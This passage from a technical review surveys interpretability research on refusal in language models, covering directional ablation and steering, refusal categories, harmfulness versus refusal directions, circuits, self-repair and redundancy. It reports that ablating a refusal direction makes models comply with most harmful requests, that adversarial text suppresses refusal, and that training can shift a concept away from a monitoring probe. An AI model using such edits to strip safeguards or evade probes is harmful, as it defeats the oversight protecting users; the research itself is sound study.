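The evidence supports necessity only in Quirke's weaker sense of reliable damage, because nobody checked whether refusal could still be read from the activations. The damage also depended on the setting. With each model's standard system prompt (its standing instructions), the ablated Qwen models complied with 78–84% of harmful requests, but the ablated Llama 2 models complied with only 4–23%. Something in the Llama 2 models could evidently still prevent harmful answers without the direction.

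The component along the refusal direction also varies when nobody edits the activations. In one small Qwen model, an adversarial text added to the request stopped refusals and lowered this component to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended to the added text instead of the request. This is evidence that the direction plays a role even without intervention, although it comes from a single text in a single model.

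General ability changed little after ablation. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 percentage points. Of all 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had any of these scores outside the original model's 99% confidence interval. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in those five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble those that models refuse.

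That explanation probably covers only part of the fall. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained refusal directions with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless prompts. Ablating these directions affected refusal about as much as ablating the difference in means did, but the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average. Some of the original drop must therefore have come from the particular vector used rather than from the loss of refusal.

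### Counting refusals

In the original study, Arditi and colleagues measured refusal mainly with a keyword test, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The test is quick to run, but it misses refusals in unusual words and wrongly counts helpful answers that contain a listed phrase. It also counts nonsense as compliance, which is a particular problem after ablation, because a badly damaged model would seem to have stopped refusing. They therefore also used a classifier that detects harmful content.

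Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured how often automatic scoring goes wrong. Three people labelled responses to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some benign but similar in wording. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, phrase matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. The remaining responses often asked for clarification, or mentioned a limitation and then gave partial help. Errors of 10% hardly matter when an edit changes the refusal rate from nearly all to nearly none, but they can hide small differences between directions or create false ones. A small replication in a Llama model suggests that refusal is redundant across layers, because leaving out the layer that seemed most important made no difference. However, its keyword list counted phrases such as "cannot be overstated" as refusals.

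### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction they found might not apply to refusals made for other reasons. Joad and colleagues divided prompts into 11 categories. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others contain requests that the model can't fulfil, that treat it as a person, or that lack necessary details. Another contains benign prompts that look harmful.

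In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. The safety categories formed one cluster, and the unclear or impossible requests formed another.

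Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had a similar effect in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Refusals of harmful prompts and over-refusals (refusals of benign prompts) increased together, as if the directions all turned one control knob. The main comparison exaggerates this similarity because the steering was so strong that Gemma refused at least 92% of both kinds of prompt whatever the direction, which left hardly any room for the directions to differ.

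Results for Llama 3 8B at a moderate strength are more informative. Over-refusal was 30–34% for all 11 directions, while refusal of harmful prompts ranged from 46% to 60%. The directions for incomplete requests and for inappropriate topics both gave 30% over-refusal, but the first gave 46% refusal of harmful prompts and the second 60%. With 100 prompts of each kind, some of this gap could be chance. Joad and colleagues call the trade-offs "nearly identical", which seems slightly too strong. (They designed the test set to give 50% on both measures before steering, but the same results list 44% and 26%, so comparisons between directions are safer than the absolute figures.)

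The directions differed more clearly in the wording of the refusals they produced, which a count of refusals does not capture. One direction was for requests that treat the model as a person, and in Gemma every refusal it produced cited the model's own limits. When asked how to steal from an old woman, a model steered with this direction replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. Most safety directions produced refusals about harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the "person" direction most often produced refusals about safety.

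After Joad and colleagues ablated a direction computed from safety prompts, the models stopped refusing most safety-related requests but still refused many others. The paper gives the remaining refusal rate on the four non-safety categories as roughly 30–50%, although its detailed figures range from 11% to 49%. Only Gemma's starting rate is known, because the researchers chose the test prompts from those Gemma refused. Its refusal rate on these categories fell from 100% to between 34% and 45%. The safety direction therefore mattered for more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, and the rest relied at least partly on something else.

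The single-category directions show that a direction can be sufficient to induce refusal but largely unnecessary for it. Adding any one of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts. But ablating any one of ten of them stopped at most 4% of its existing refusals, and ablating the other stopped 14%. The choice of prompts could matter more than the category. Two directions computed from different prompts in the same safety dataset stopped 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals when ablated.

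Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from a mix of all the categories stopped 70–87% of refusals, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. In their detailed results, however, the 87% came from safety prompts alone, and the figures for the other two models came from the best of five filtered mixes. Unfiltered mixes averaged only 27–46%, but that is still more than most single-category directions achieved, which suggests that different refusals have something in common.

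Sparse autoencoders offer a possible explanation. At each of three depths in Gemma, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 latents for each of 11 categories by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At each depth, between 878 and 893 latents ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The other top-ranked latents, such as those related to legal disclaimers, were specific to one or a few categories. If each direction is a different weighted sum of mostly the same latents, directions with low cosine similarity could still have similar effects.

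The overlap is probably less impressive than it looks. Ten of the 11 categories were compared with the same pool of benign prompts, and few latents are active at any one token, so such long lists may include many latents that barely distinguish the prompts. A test with only the top ten latents per category is more convincing. Adding their average direction increased refusals and over-refusals, while random sets of latents had much weaker and less regular effects.

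### Concept cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for entire regions of directions that control refusal. Such a region, which they call a concept cone, contains every vector of the form

$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_nb_n,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

where the $b_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive. They used gradient descent to find $b_i$ for which the whole cone would work, then tested 256 random directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller Qwen models.

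These results contradict the uniqueness of the refusal direction, but they don't establish that refusal has several mechanisms. Suppose that later layers respond only to the component along a single direction $u$. Five orthogonal unit vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ with $u$. For any unit vector $r$ in their cone, the coefficients add up to at least 1, so

$$r\cdot u=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i\;\ge\;0.45.$$

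Adding any direction in the cone would move the activation along $u$ at least about 45% as far as adding $u$ itself. A single effective direction would therefore be enough to produce a five-dimensional cone in steering experiments. In $n$ dimensions the minimum is $1/\sqrt n$, which falls as $n$ grows. The weakest directions in the experiments also became less effective as $n$ grew.

Ablation seems harder to explain in this way, because removing a direction whose cosine with $u$ is 0.45 removes only 20% of a feature along $u$. But ablating $b_i$ also removes everything else along $b_i$, including its overlap with $u$. If $h\cdot u=10$, $h\cdot b_i=25$ and $b_i\cdot u=0.4$, ablation subtracts $25\times0.4=10$ from the component along $u$, which falls to zero. In this case, ablation works like steering in the negative direction. Whether this happens in the models is an open question, but if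 it does, a cone that works for both operations could still depend on one downstream variable.

Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that orthogonal directions can interact. They found a direction at right angles to the difference in means that also controlled refusal. Ablating either of the two reduced the cosine between the activations and the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer considered,

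$$\cos(h,\lambda)=\cos(h_{-\mu},\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(h,\mu)=\cos(h_{-\lambda},\mu),$$

where $h_{-\mu}$ is the activation when the model runs with $\mu$ ablated. In other words, removing one direction does not change how strongly the other is present.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met this condition. Each reduced refusal more than a random vector did, though later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together reduced refusal further, with diminishing returns. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not have this additional effect. They conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

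The results are better evidence for separate signals than for separate mechanisms. Removing each direction alone reduced refusal, which should have stayed largely intact if several mechanisms could each produce it alone. One possible explanation is that several signals add up and the model refuses when the total is high enough. Removing more signals would then stop more refusals, as happened in Gemma. The training condition also applied only to the last prompt token, and two signals that are independent there can still combine at a later step.

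Wollschläger and colleagues biased their search towards a common outcome by training all the directions on the same target responses, which the model had generated under interventions with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have limited their ability to find distinct mechanisms. Jacob G-W's search for code vectors had a similar limitation.

The paper found that changing the prompt could weaken one independent direction and stop some refusals, so the direction can be influenced without editing the model's internals. However, the prompts were optimised to have this effect, and the direction may matter less for ordinary prompts.

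### Harmfulness and refusal

The original contrast mixed harmfulness with refusal, because in most training examples the harmful requests are also the ones that the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by looking at harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted had activations closer to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, their activations were closer to those of accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues infer that activations mainly reflect harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

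A direction computed at each position gave a similar picture. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, although adding either one could make the model refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Their examples illustrate the typical results:

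| Request | Without steering | Steering with harmfulness direction | Adding refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness results are the more convincing part of this test because the same direction makes a model both decline an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. Unlike a general preference for refusal phrases, a change in how later layers assess the request can explain both responses.

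The refusal results are ambiguous because "No" is both an answer and a refusal-like word. On harmful requests, the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which suggests that it makes negative words more likely regardless of the question. On harmless requests, the same effect could keep the answer at "No" even if the direction also made the request seem more harmful. Neutral labels such as A and B would make the test clearer. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the direction may produce refusal by eliciting refusal tokens directly, rather than through a more general concept of declining to answer.

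Separating the harmfulness and refusal directions is still useful because harmfulness often remained readable after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) had stopped refusals, or after further training had taught a model to comply. In Qwen2, a detector based on the model's harmfulness representation correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but describes jailbreaks as suppressing both. How much of the harmfulness signal survives may therefore depend on the jailbreak and the model.

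Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. Joad and colleagues found diverse refusal directions, but their 11 categories included many requests that were not harmful. Their directions for hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and professional advice had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.92. Refusals for similar reasons may have fairly similar directions, even though there isn't one direction for every kind of refusal.

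### A shared path after the edit

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined how adding a refusal vector changes a model's output. They treated the model as a network of attention and MLP components joined by edges, and estimated how much each edge contributed to the difference between steered and unsteered predictions. They then looked for a circuit, a set of edges that could reproduce most of the steering effect.

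To test a circuit $C$, they steered the model but kept every edge outside $C$ at its unsteered value. They measured its faithfulness as

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the steered model's preferred token minus the logit of the unsteered model's preferred token. $M$ is the full steered model and $\varnothing$ is the unsteered one, so a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole effect. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, circuits with 8–11% of the edges reached a faithfulness of 0.85. The remaining edges reproduced almost none of the effect.

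In the Gemma and Llama models, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference in means with a vector trained to predict example responses and a vector trained to prefer one response over another. Cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10–0.42, but the circuits found with them shared about 90% of their edges. Circuits found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size reproduced less than 10%.

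The swapping test is good evidence that different refusal vectors act through many of the same components. This overlap could explain why vectors with low cosine similarity have similar effects, as Joad and colleagues also found. But the components may not perform the same computation each time, because an edge carries a high-dimensional vector and two interventions could use different parts of it.

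The shared circuit may also not be specific to refusal. The study applied all the vectors at the same layer and covered no other behaviour. Steering sentiment from that layer might use many of the same edges, which would make the circuit a common route for steering rather than a refusal mechanism. A circuit for another behaviour would therefore be a more demanding control than a random circuit.

Cheng and colleagues also tested what attention contributes. An attention head has attention weights and values, and the values determine what it copies from each position. Steering with the difference-in-means vector while keeping all the attention weights as they were without steering reduced the effect by only 8.83% on average, and by 3% to 15% in individual tests. Keeping the values fixed reduced the effect by 64%.

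This is less surprising given that the researchers added the vector at every token, so attention didn't have to find a refusal signal at one position and move it to another. In an ordinary refusal, the model has to find the harmful part of a request, and the adversarial text that Arditi and colleagues studied changed what the relevant attention heads attended to. Steering can therefore skip steps that the model needs to refuse without intervention.

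When Cheng and colleagues followed the vector through individual attention heads, the top-ranked tokens for some heads included words such as "prohibition" and "never". This happened even with a vector that yielded only meaningless tokens when they decoded it directly. They picked the displayed words from each head's top 20, so the lists look tidier than the full results. Still, the finding suggests that later components can turn different vectors into related refusal signals.

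They then set 85–96% of each vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model. The vectors kept most of their effect, and the remaining coordinates overlapped more than chance would predict. The method kept coordinates to which the output was sensitive, and that sensitivity depends heavily on the later layers, which are the same for all three vectors. The overlap is therefore further evidence of a shared response after the edit, and doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors themselves are alike.

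### Which claims hold for refusal

There is strong evidence that adding a single direction is enough to cause refusal. Directions found by several methods increase refusal in many chat models, often by too much for scoring errors to explain. The main uncertainty is whether adding a direction changes how the model assesses a request or mainly makes the words that usually begin a refusal more likely.

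Some directions are necessary for refusal in some settings, but only in the weak sense. Ablating the direction that Arditi and colleagues selected greatly reduced refusal in most of their tests, but Llama 2 often still refused when given its system prompt. Ablating a safety direction also left many non-safety refusals intact. A strict test of necessity would first have to make refusal information unreadable at every relevant layer and token. Researchers would need to define that information carefully, since a model could lose its refusal signal and still represent a request as harmful.

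The evidence on specificity is mixed. Ablation usually leaves general knowledge and reasoning nearly unchanged, but this doesn't show that it affects only refusal. Intervening on the original refusal direction also changes TruthfulQA scores, and intervening on a safety direction affects refusals unrelated to safety. Strong steering makes models refuse benign requests, so it doesn't preserve the distinction between harmful and benign requests that refusal training is meant to teach.

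The refusal direction is not unique. Concept cones, the 11 category directions and the separate harmfulness direction are all alternatives to it. It may still be true, more narrowly, that many directions feed into a smaller set of later steps that produce refusals. The circuit study supports this for edits made at one layer. To establish it more generally, researchers would have to find the same steps when models refuse without steering, and show that steering towards other behaviours doesn't rely on those steps as heavily.

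## Redundancy and compensation

A behaviour often survives the removal of a direction that can produce it. Pythia still classified the sentiment of film reviews better than chance without the sentiment direction, and Llama 2 models with a system prompt often still refused harmful requests without the refusal direction. The direction may never have contributed to the behaviour that survived, or it may have contributed and the model reached the same output another way after the direction was removed. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to measure what happens inside the model after the edit to tell them apart.

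### Why a behaviour survives

Suppose a researcher ablates $\hat v$ at one layer and one token position, and the behaviour continues. Later layers may have written the component back. Attention may have brought the same information from other token positions. Or other components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, may have produced the behaviour without using $\hat v$. (The edited layer may also hold several copies of the information along different directions, as in Jiang's small models. Refitting a probe tests for that.)

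| Explanation | What to measure | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers rewrite the component | $h\cdot\hat v$ at every later layer, with and without the ablation | The component returns towards its normal value, and the behaviour fails if the researcher keeps it at zero |
| Other positions hold the information | The effect of ablating one position and of ablating all of them | Ablating one position does little and ablating all of them does a lot |
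| Other components take over | Each later component's contribution to the output, with and without the ablation | The contributions grow, and the behaviour fails if the researcher holds them at their normal values |

Other components can also sustain a behaviour without changing at all, if their normal contributions were already enough. That is redundancy, whereas a change in what they contribute is compensation. To separate the two for an attention head, researchers compare its direct effect $D$, the amount its own output adds to a token's logit, with its total effect $T$, the fall in that logit when they ablate the head and let the rest of the model respond. The fraction that later layers repair is

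$$\frac{D-T}{D}.$$

If a head adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.8, later layers have compensated for 60% of the loss. If the logit falls by the full 2 and the model still answers correctly, later layers did not compensate, and the other components were already contributing enough to produce the right answer.

The sentiment and refusal experiments each ablated a direction at every layer and token, which also removed anything later layers wrote back along that direction and any copies along it at other positions. The surviving behaviour must therefore have come from information along other directions, or from parts of the model that never depended on the ablated one.

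### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers first saw compensation clearly in the attention heads that copy names in GPT-2. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated all of these heads at once, and the logit gap between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little, copied the name instead.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. Another attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so exposure to missing units doesn't explain the effect.

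The change in the late MLP layers shows that compensation doesn't require a backup component. Suppose a later component subtracts a third of the score that earlier components give a token. If the earlier score is 6, the later component subtracts 2, leaving 4. If an ablation lowers the earlier score to 3, the later component subtracts only 1, leaving 2. The final score therefore falls by 2 rather than 3, because the later component subtracts less. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to an attention mechanism of this kind.

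Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a single task. Self-repair was common but usually incomplete. It varied greatly between prompts, and on some it more than replaced the lost effect. Small sets of neurons contributed by suppressing a token less after the ablation, and the final LayerNorm restored up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

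LayerNorm contributes to self-repair by rescaling what remains in the stream after an ablation. Suppose that one head adds 2 to the right token's logit and everything else adds 10, and that ablating the head shrinks the stream by 4%. Normalisation then enlarges the remaining contribution to $10/0.96\approx10.42$. The logit falls by 1.58 instead of 2, so normalisation seems to have repaired 21% of the loss. But it also enlarges the logits of rival tokens. If a rival started with a logit of 9, the gap between the two falls from 3 to 1.04, compared with 1 without rescaling. Normalisation repaired only 2% of the loss in the gap. Self-repair measured in logits may therefore be largely a change of scale that hardly affects which token ranks highest.

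These studies all ablated heads or layers, whereas a direction in the residual stream usually contains the outputs of many components. The same responses can occur after directional ablation, but the published percentages don't apply to it.

### Recovery after a rotation

A more recent experiment edited a small subspace of the stream instead of a model component. To find this subspace, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* removes the activations' projection onto the output-matrix row for the token that the model is about to predict, then takes the directions along which the remaining activations differ most between the test prompts. The subspace has 2 to 12 dimensions, in models whose streams have 2,880 to 8,192, and it doesn't correspond to a named concept such as sentiment.

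The experiment rotated this part of the activation once, by an average of 101.7°, about an eighth of the way through each of ten models. By the second-last layer, the angle between the edited and unedited versions had fallen to 0.19–1.72° in the seven dense models, which pass every token through all of their weights. In the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, it fell to 1.76–4.70°. On a more varied set of prompts, the angle in one of those three was still about 30°.

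Later layers could produce such a small final angle without correcting the edit, by adding so much to the stream that the edit no longer matters. For example, if a component one unit long is rotated by 102° and later layers add 49 units in its original direction, the final angle is only 1.1°. This dilution is a less likely explanation for the smallest angle, 0.19°, because the component would have to grow to about 300 times its original length. Measuring the length of the difference between the edited and unedited activations would distinguish the two explanations, because it shrinks if later layers cancel the edit and stays the same if they only dilute it.

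Under either explanation, a single early edit is a weak test of what the subspace does. The same study therefore applied a fixed random rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the network, where fewer layers remain to repair the damage. The first generated token changed in 64% of cases. In 42% of classified outputs, the model produced a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story, compared with 1.5% when the rotation affected random directions. The two experiments also used different prompts and outcome measures, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to repair alone.

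### Information that arrives from other positions

An early edit can also fail because the information has not yet reached the edited token. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) studied this in Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. In the main task, the model had to identify the language of a passage and look up the matching symbol in a table, which might, for instance, pair Spanish with 7. Mazaheri copied the activation at the last token of a prompt about one language into the same position in a prompt about another.

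The test used a Jacobian lens to track whether the new language then became readable at that position. The lens estimates an activation's average effect on the final layer and lists the tokens that the activation makes more likely. Copying the activation at layer 39 had 25 to 38 times the effect of copying anything at any depth below the middle layers where the transfer worked. Copying only the attention output at layer 39 had 85% of the effect of copying the whole stream. None of the MLP outputs that Mazaheri tested in those layers helped. Attention therefore seems to bring the language into the last position fairly late.

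The answers changed at about the same depth. Copying pushed the model towards the symbol for the new language at layer 36 and later, but not at any layer up to 33. So a researcher who ablated language at the last token at layer 20 would probably see no damage and might conclude that the model didn't need it, even though the relevant information was still elsewhere. Copying activations in the passage, the obvious source, transferred nothing, and Mazaheri does not identify the source. Perhaps no single stretch of the passage holds enough of the information to change the result.

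These experiments also distinguish whether an edit put a value in place from whether that value survived the later layers. Reading the stream three to five layers after the edit tests the first, and reading it near the end tests the second. An early edit can pass the first test and fail the second, in which case a late reading alone would make it look as though the early layers couldn't represent the variable. Mazaheri suspects that later layers derive the old value again and overwrite the new one, but didn't measure this directly.

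Even when the model had gathered information about the language in one place, a single direction did not account for the whole effect of copying the activation. The direction for the right language influenced the answer more specifically than directions for wrong languages did, but removing it left at least half of the effect. The copied activation must therefore also have carried useful information outside that direction.

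Readability poorly predicted how much each component affected the answer. Three components changed the lens reading by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A linear probe identified the language with 57.5% accuracy in prompts that didn't require it, compared with 9% after Mazaheri shuffled the labels. A component that becomes readable again after an ablation may therefore not have regained its influence on the output.

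### Removing one unit of several

Sparse autoencoders divide activations into much smaller pieces, which makes redundancy among them more likely. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for latents behind the default assistant character and four role-played personas in Gemma 3 4B. One latent made the model stop playing a persona and describe what playing it would feel like. Others made the personas more formal or gave them the assistant's habit of offering help. But ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour associated with it.

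How the study chose its latents partly explains this result. Danilov and colleagues kept a latent only if steering with it produced a consistent effect, and they steered with twice its highest activation in the dataset. Suppose five latents each normally contribute 1 to a total, and a behaviour appears whenever the total exceeds 3. Ablating one latent leaves 4, so the behaviour continues. If the latent's highest activation is four times its normal level, steering at twice that maximum adds 8, which is enough to produce the behaviour without the other latents. Steering with a latent can therefore easily produce a behaviour that ablating it doesn't remove, even if the model uses that latent all the time.

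Negative steering, which the study also used, is not a substitute for ablation. It subtracts a fixed amount even where the latent is inactive, and it lowers any other latent whose direction overlaps. So it could suppress several redundant latents at once, or push the activation to values the model never normally produces.

A better way to detect redundancy is to remove two parts together and then restore each one separately. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, did this in a model with four parallel residual streams, numbered 0 to 3. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the change in the model's predictions disappeared:

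$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{change with one stream missing}}{\text{change with both missing}}.$$

With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring only stream 0 gave 81% recovery, and restoring only stream 2 gave 75%. Peng and colleagues conclude that each stream could largely substitute for the other. Streams 1 and 3 were less evenly matched, although their representations were fairly similar. Restoring stream 3 gave 82% recovery, and restoring stream 1 gave 67%.

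The choice of measure weakens the case for redundancy, however. Peng and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For small changes in the logits, it grows roughly with the square of the change. If two streams contribute equally and neither can replace the other, losing both changes the logits twice as much as losing one and produces four times the divergence. Restoring one stream after losing both would therefore give a 75% recovery without any redundancy. Some of the divergences in the experiment were too large for this approximation to be reliable, but the example shows that a 75% recovery is not clear evidence of redundancy.

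Measuring the logits directly avoids this problem. Two equal contributions that add up would each recover 50%, and two interchangeable ones would each recover nearly 100%. Researchers could run the same test on two steering directions by ablating both and then restoring each in turn. They would have to restore the components from an unedited run, because adding a standard steering vector would test sufficiency instead.

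### Facts spread over many neurons

Factual recall is redundant in several ways. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg repeatedly patched an entity's representation to find the smallest set of layers that could still retrieve a fact about it. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the layers in these sets were often not consecutive. When several sets can each retrieve the fact, a layer in one set can be dispensable because the model can use another set.

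Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a fact spread this widely can still have a readable representation. They examined neurons, the hidden units of MLP blocks. Each neuron makes a small single-direction edit to the residual stream by adding a fixed vector in proportion to its activation. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

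The result depends on interpreting neurons by what they add to the output rather than by the texts that activate them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it raised the score of "John". Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

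Their findings show that a fact spread across many neurons isn't necessarily hard to interpret. If 30 neurons contribute to an answer, ablating them one at a time may give 30 negative results and miss the mechanism, but a researcher can still examine what each neuron adds. Those contributions don't fully explain the answer, since they don't show how earlier layers activated the right neurons together.

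In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, chosen separately for each token. The prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most activations at any given token were therefore dispensable for average prediction, although the model could have lost a rare fact or skill with little change in the average loss.

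*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each prediction fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. If the number of neurons involved in individual facts also grows with model size, which neither study tested, ablating single neurons will become less informative as models grow.

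### Training around a projection

Everything so far concerns a model with fixed weights, which can respond to an ablation only with the components that it already has. Training can create new ones. Suppose that a developer removes the direction $\hat v$ at one layer throughout training, so that later layers receive $Ph$, where $P=I-\hat v\hat v^{\mathsf T}$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $Ph$, the gradient that reaches the original activation is

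$$\nabla_h L(Ph)=P\,g.$$

This gradient has no component along $\hat v$. Changing the activation along this blocked direction therefore doesn't reduce the loss, but changing it along other directions still can. If the concept helps with the task, gradient descent will tend to make earlier layers write it along those other directions.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible outcomes when training penalises a concept that a probe detects. The concept can move to another direction, where the old probe misses it but a new linear probe finds it. Training can also erase the concept from the layer, or the concept can remain there in a non-linear form that no linear probe can read.

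A simple code with two coordinates shows how the non-linear form works. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $s$ be a random sign unrelated to $y$, and let the activation be

$$h=(s,\;sy).$$

The coordinates $s$ and $sy$ have the same sign when $y=1$ and opposite signs when $y=-1$. Both classes average $(0,0)$, so by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant one. But the product of the coordinates is always $s\cdot sy=y$, so the classes differ in covariance, which measures how the coordinates vary together.

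Fel and colleagues trained an image model to recognise birds using pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird, so the model could have relied on either the bird or the background. Projecting out the background direction, or applying LEACE, could leave information about the background in the covariance, and a quadratic probe recovered it.

In most of the settings tested, including language models with up to 32 billion parameters, the outcome was less extreme, and refitting a linear probe was enough to recover the concept. The original probe stayed largely reliable when training used its score only to decide which responses to reward. It became much less reliable when gradients could flow through the score, because training could then lower a response's score by changing the activations the probe read, without changing the response itself.

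Further training can change which direction a model uses for a behaviour. If a team finds a direction, trains the model further with that direction blocked, and later finds that ablating it has no effect, the model may still rely on the same concept along a new direction. Self-repair, by contrast, happens within a single forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, but an ablation experiment would give the same negative result in both cases.

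### Why redundancy affects ablation and steering differently

Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever either of two signals is present, and the model normally produces both. Because of this redundancy, ablating one signal doesn't change the behaviour, even though the model uses that signal. Steering can still reveal the signal's effect, because adding it to a run that has neither signal produces the behaviour.

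Redundancy can make it weak evidence against a direction's use when a behaviour survives ablation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that the model normally uses a direction, and that ablating an unused direction leaves the behaviour intact 95% of the time. Without redundancy, ablating a used direction might leave the behaviour intact only 10% of the time, so seeing it survive would lower the probability that the model uses the direction from 50% to about 10%. If redundancy raises the survival rate for used directions to 60%, the same result lowers that probability only to about 39%.

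A positive steering result is still evidence that a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, because the behaviour appeared when the researcher added the direction. It is much weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction, as Wang and Veitch showed with their trained edits. If steering works for 90% of used directions and 50% of unused ones, a success raises a prior probability of 50% that the model uses the direction to only 64%.

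Negative results from steering have a similar weakness to those from ablation. If the other signal is already present, adding more of the first may change nothing. Later layers can also counteract or dilute an added vector, as they may have done with the rotated subspace. A researcher should therefore try steering where the behaviour is absent, and at more than one layer, before concluding that a direction has no effect.

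When ablating a direction destroys a behaviour, redundancy doesn't complicate the result, because any backup was evidently not enough to preserve the behaviour. It is still unclear whether the edit removed the relevant information or damaged something else. Runs without any intervention can also provide evidence that the model normally uses a direction. For example, the activations' component along the refusal direction fell when an adversarial text stopped refusals. This can't establish cause by itself, but it measures the model's ordinary activity, which neither a successful steering vector nor a failed ablation does.

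## Attributing output changes to categories of tokens

An edit that raises a model's average prediction loss by 0.01 may have made every prediction slightly worse or a few much worse. Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring the change at each token and grouping the tokens into categories, such as numbers, punctuation and function words. This shows which predictions the edit changed, but it is weaker evidence about how the model normally makes them, because an edit can affect the same tokens in several ways.

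### Measuring the change at each position

The measurement needs two runs of the model on the same text, one with the edit and one without. At each position, let $p$ be the probabilities without the edit, $p'$ the probabilities with it, and $y$ the token that actually comes next. Researchers commonly use the change in loss or the KL divergence:

$$\Delta L=\log p(y)-\log p'(y),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{p'(z)}.$$

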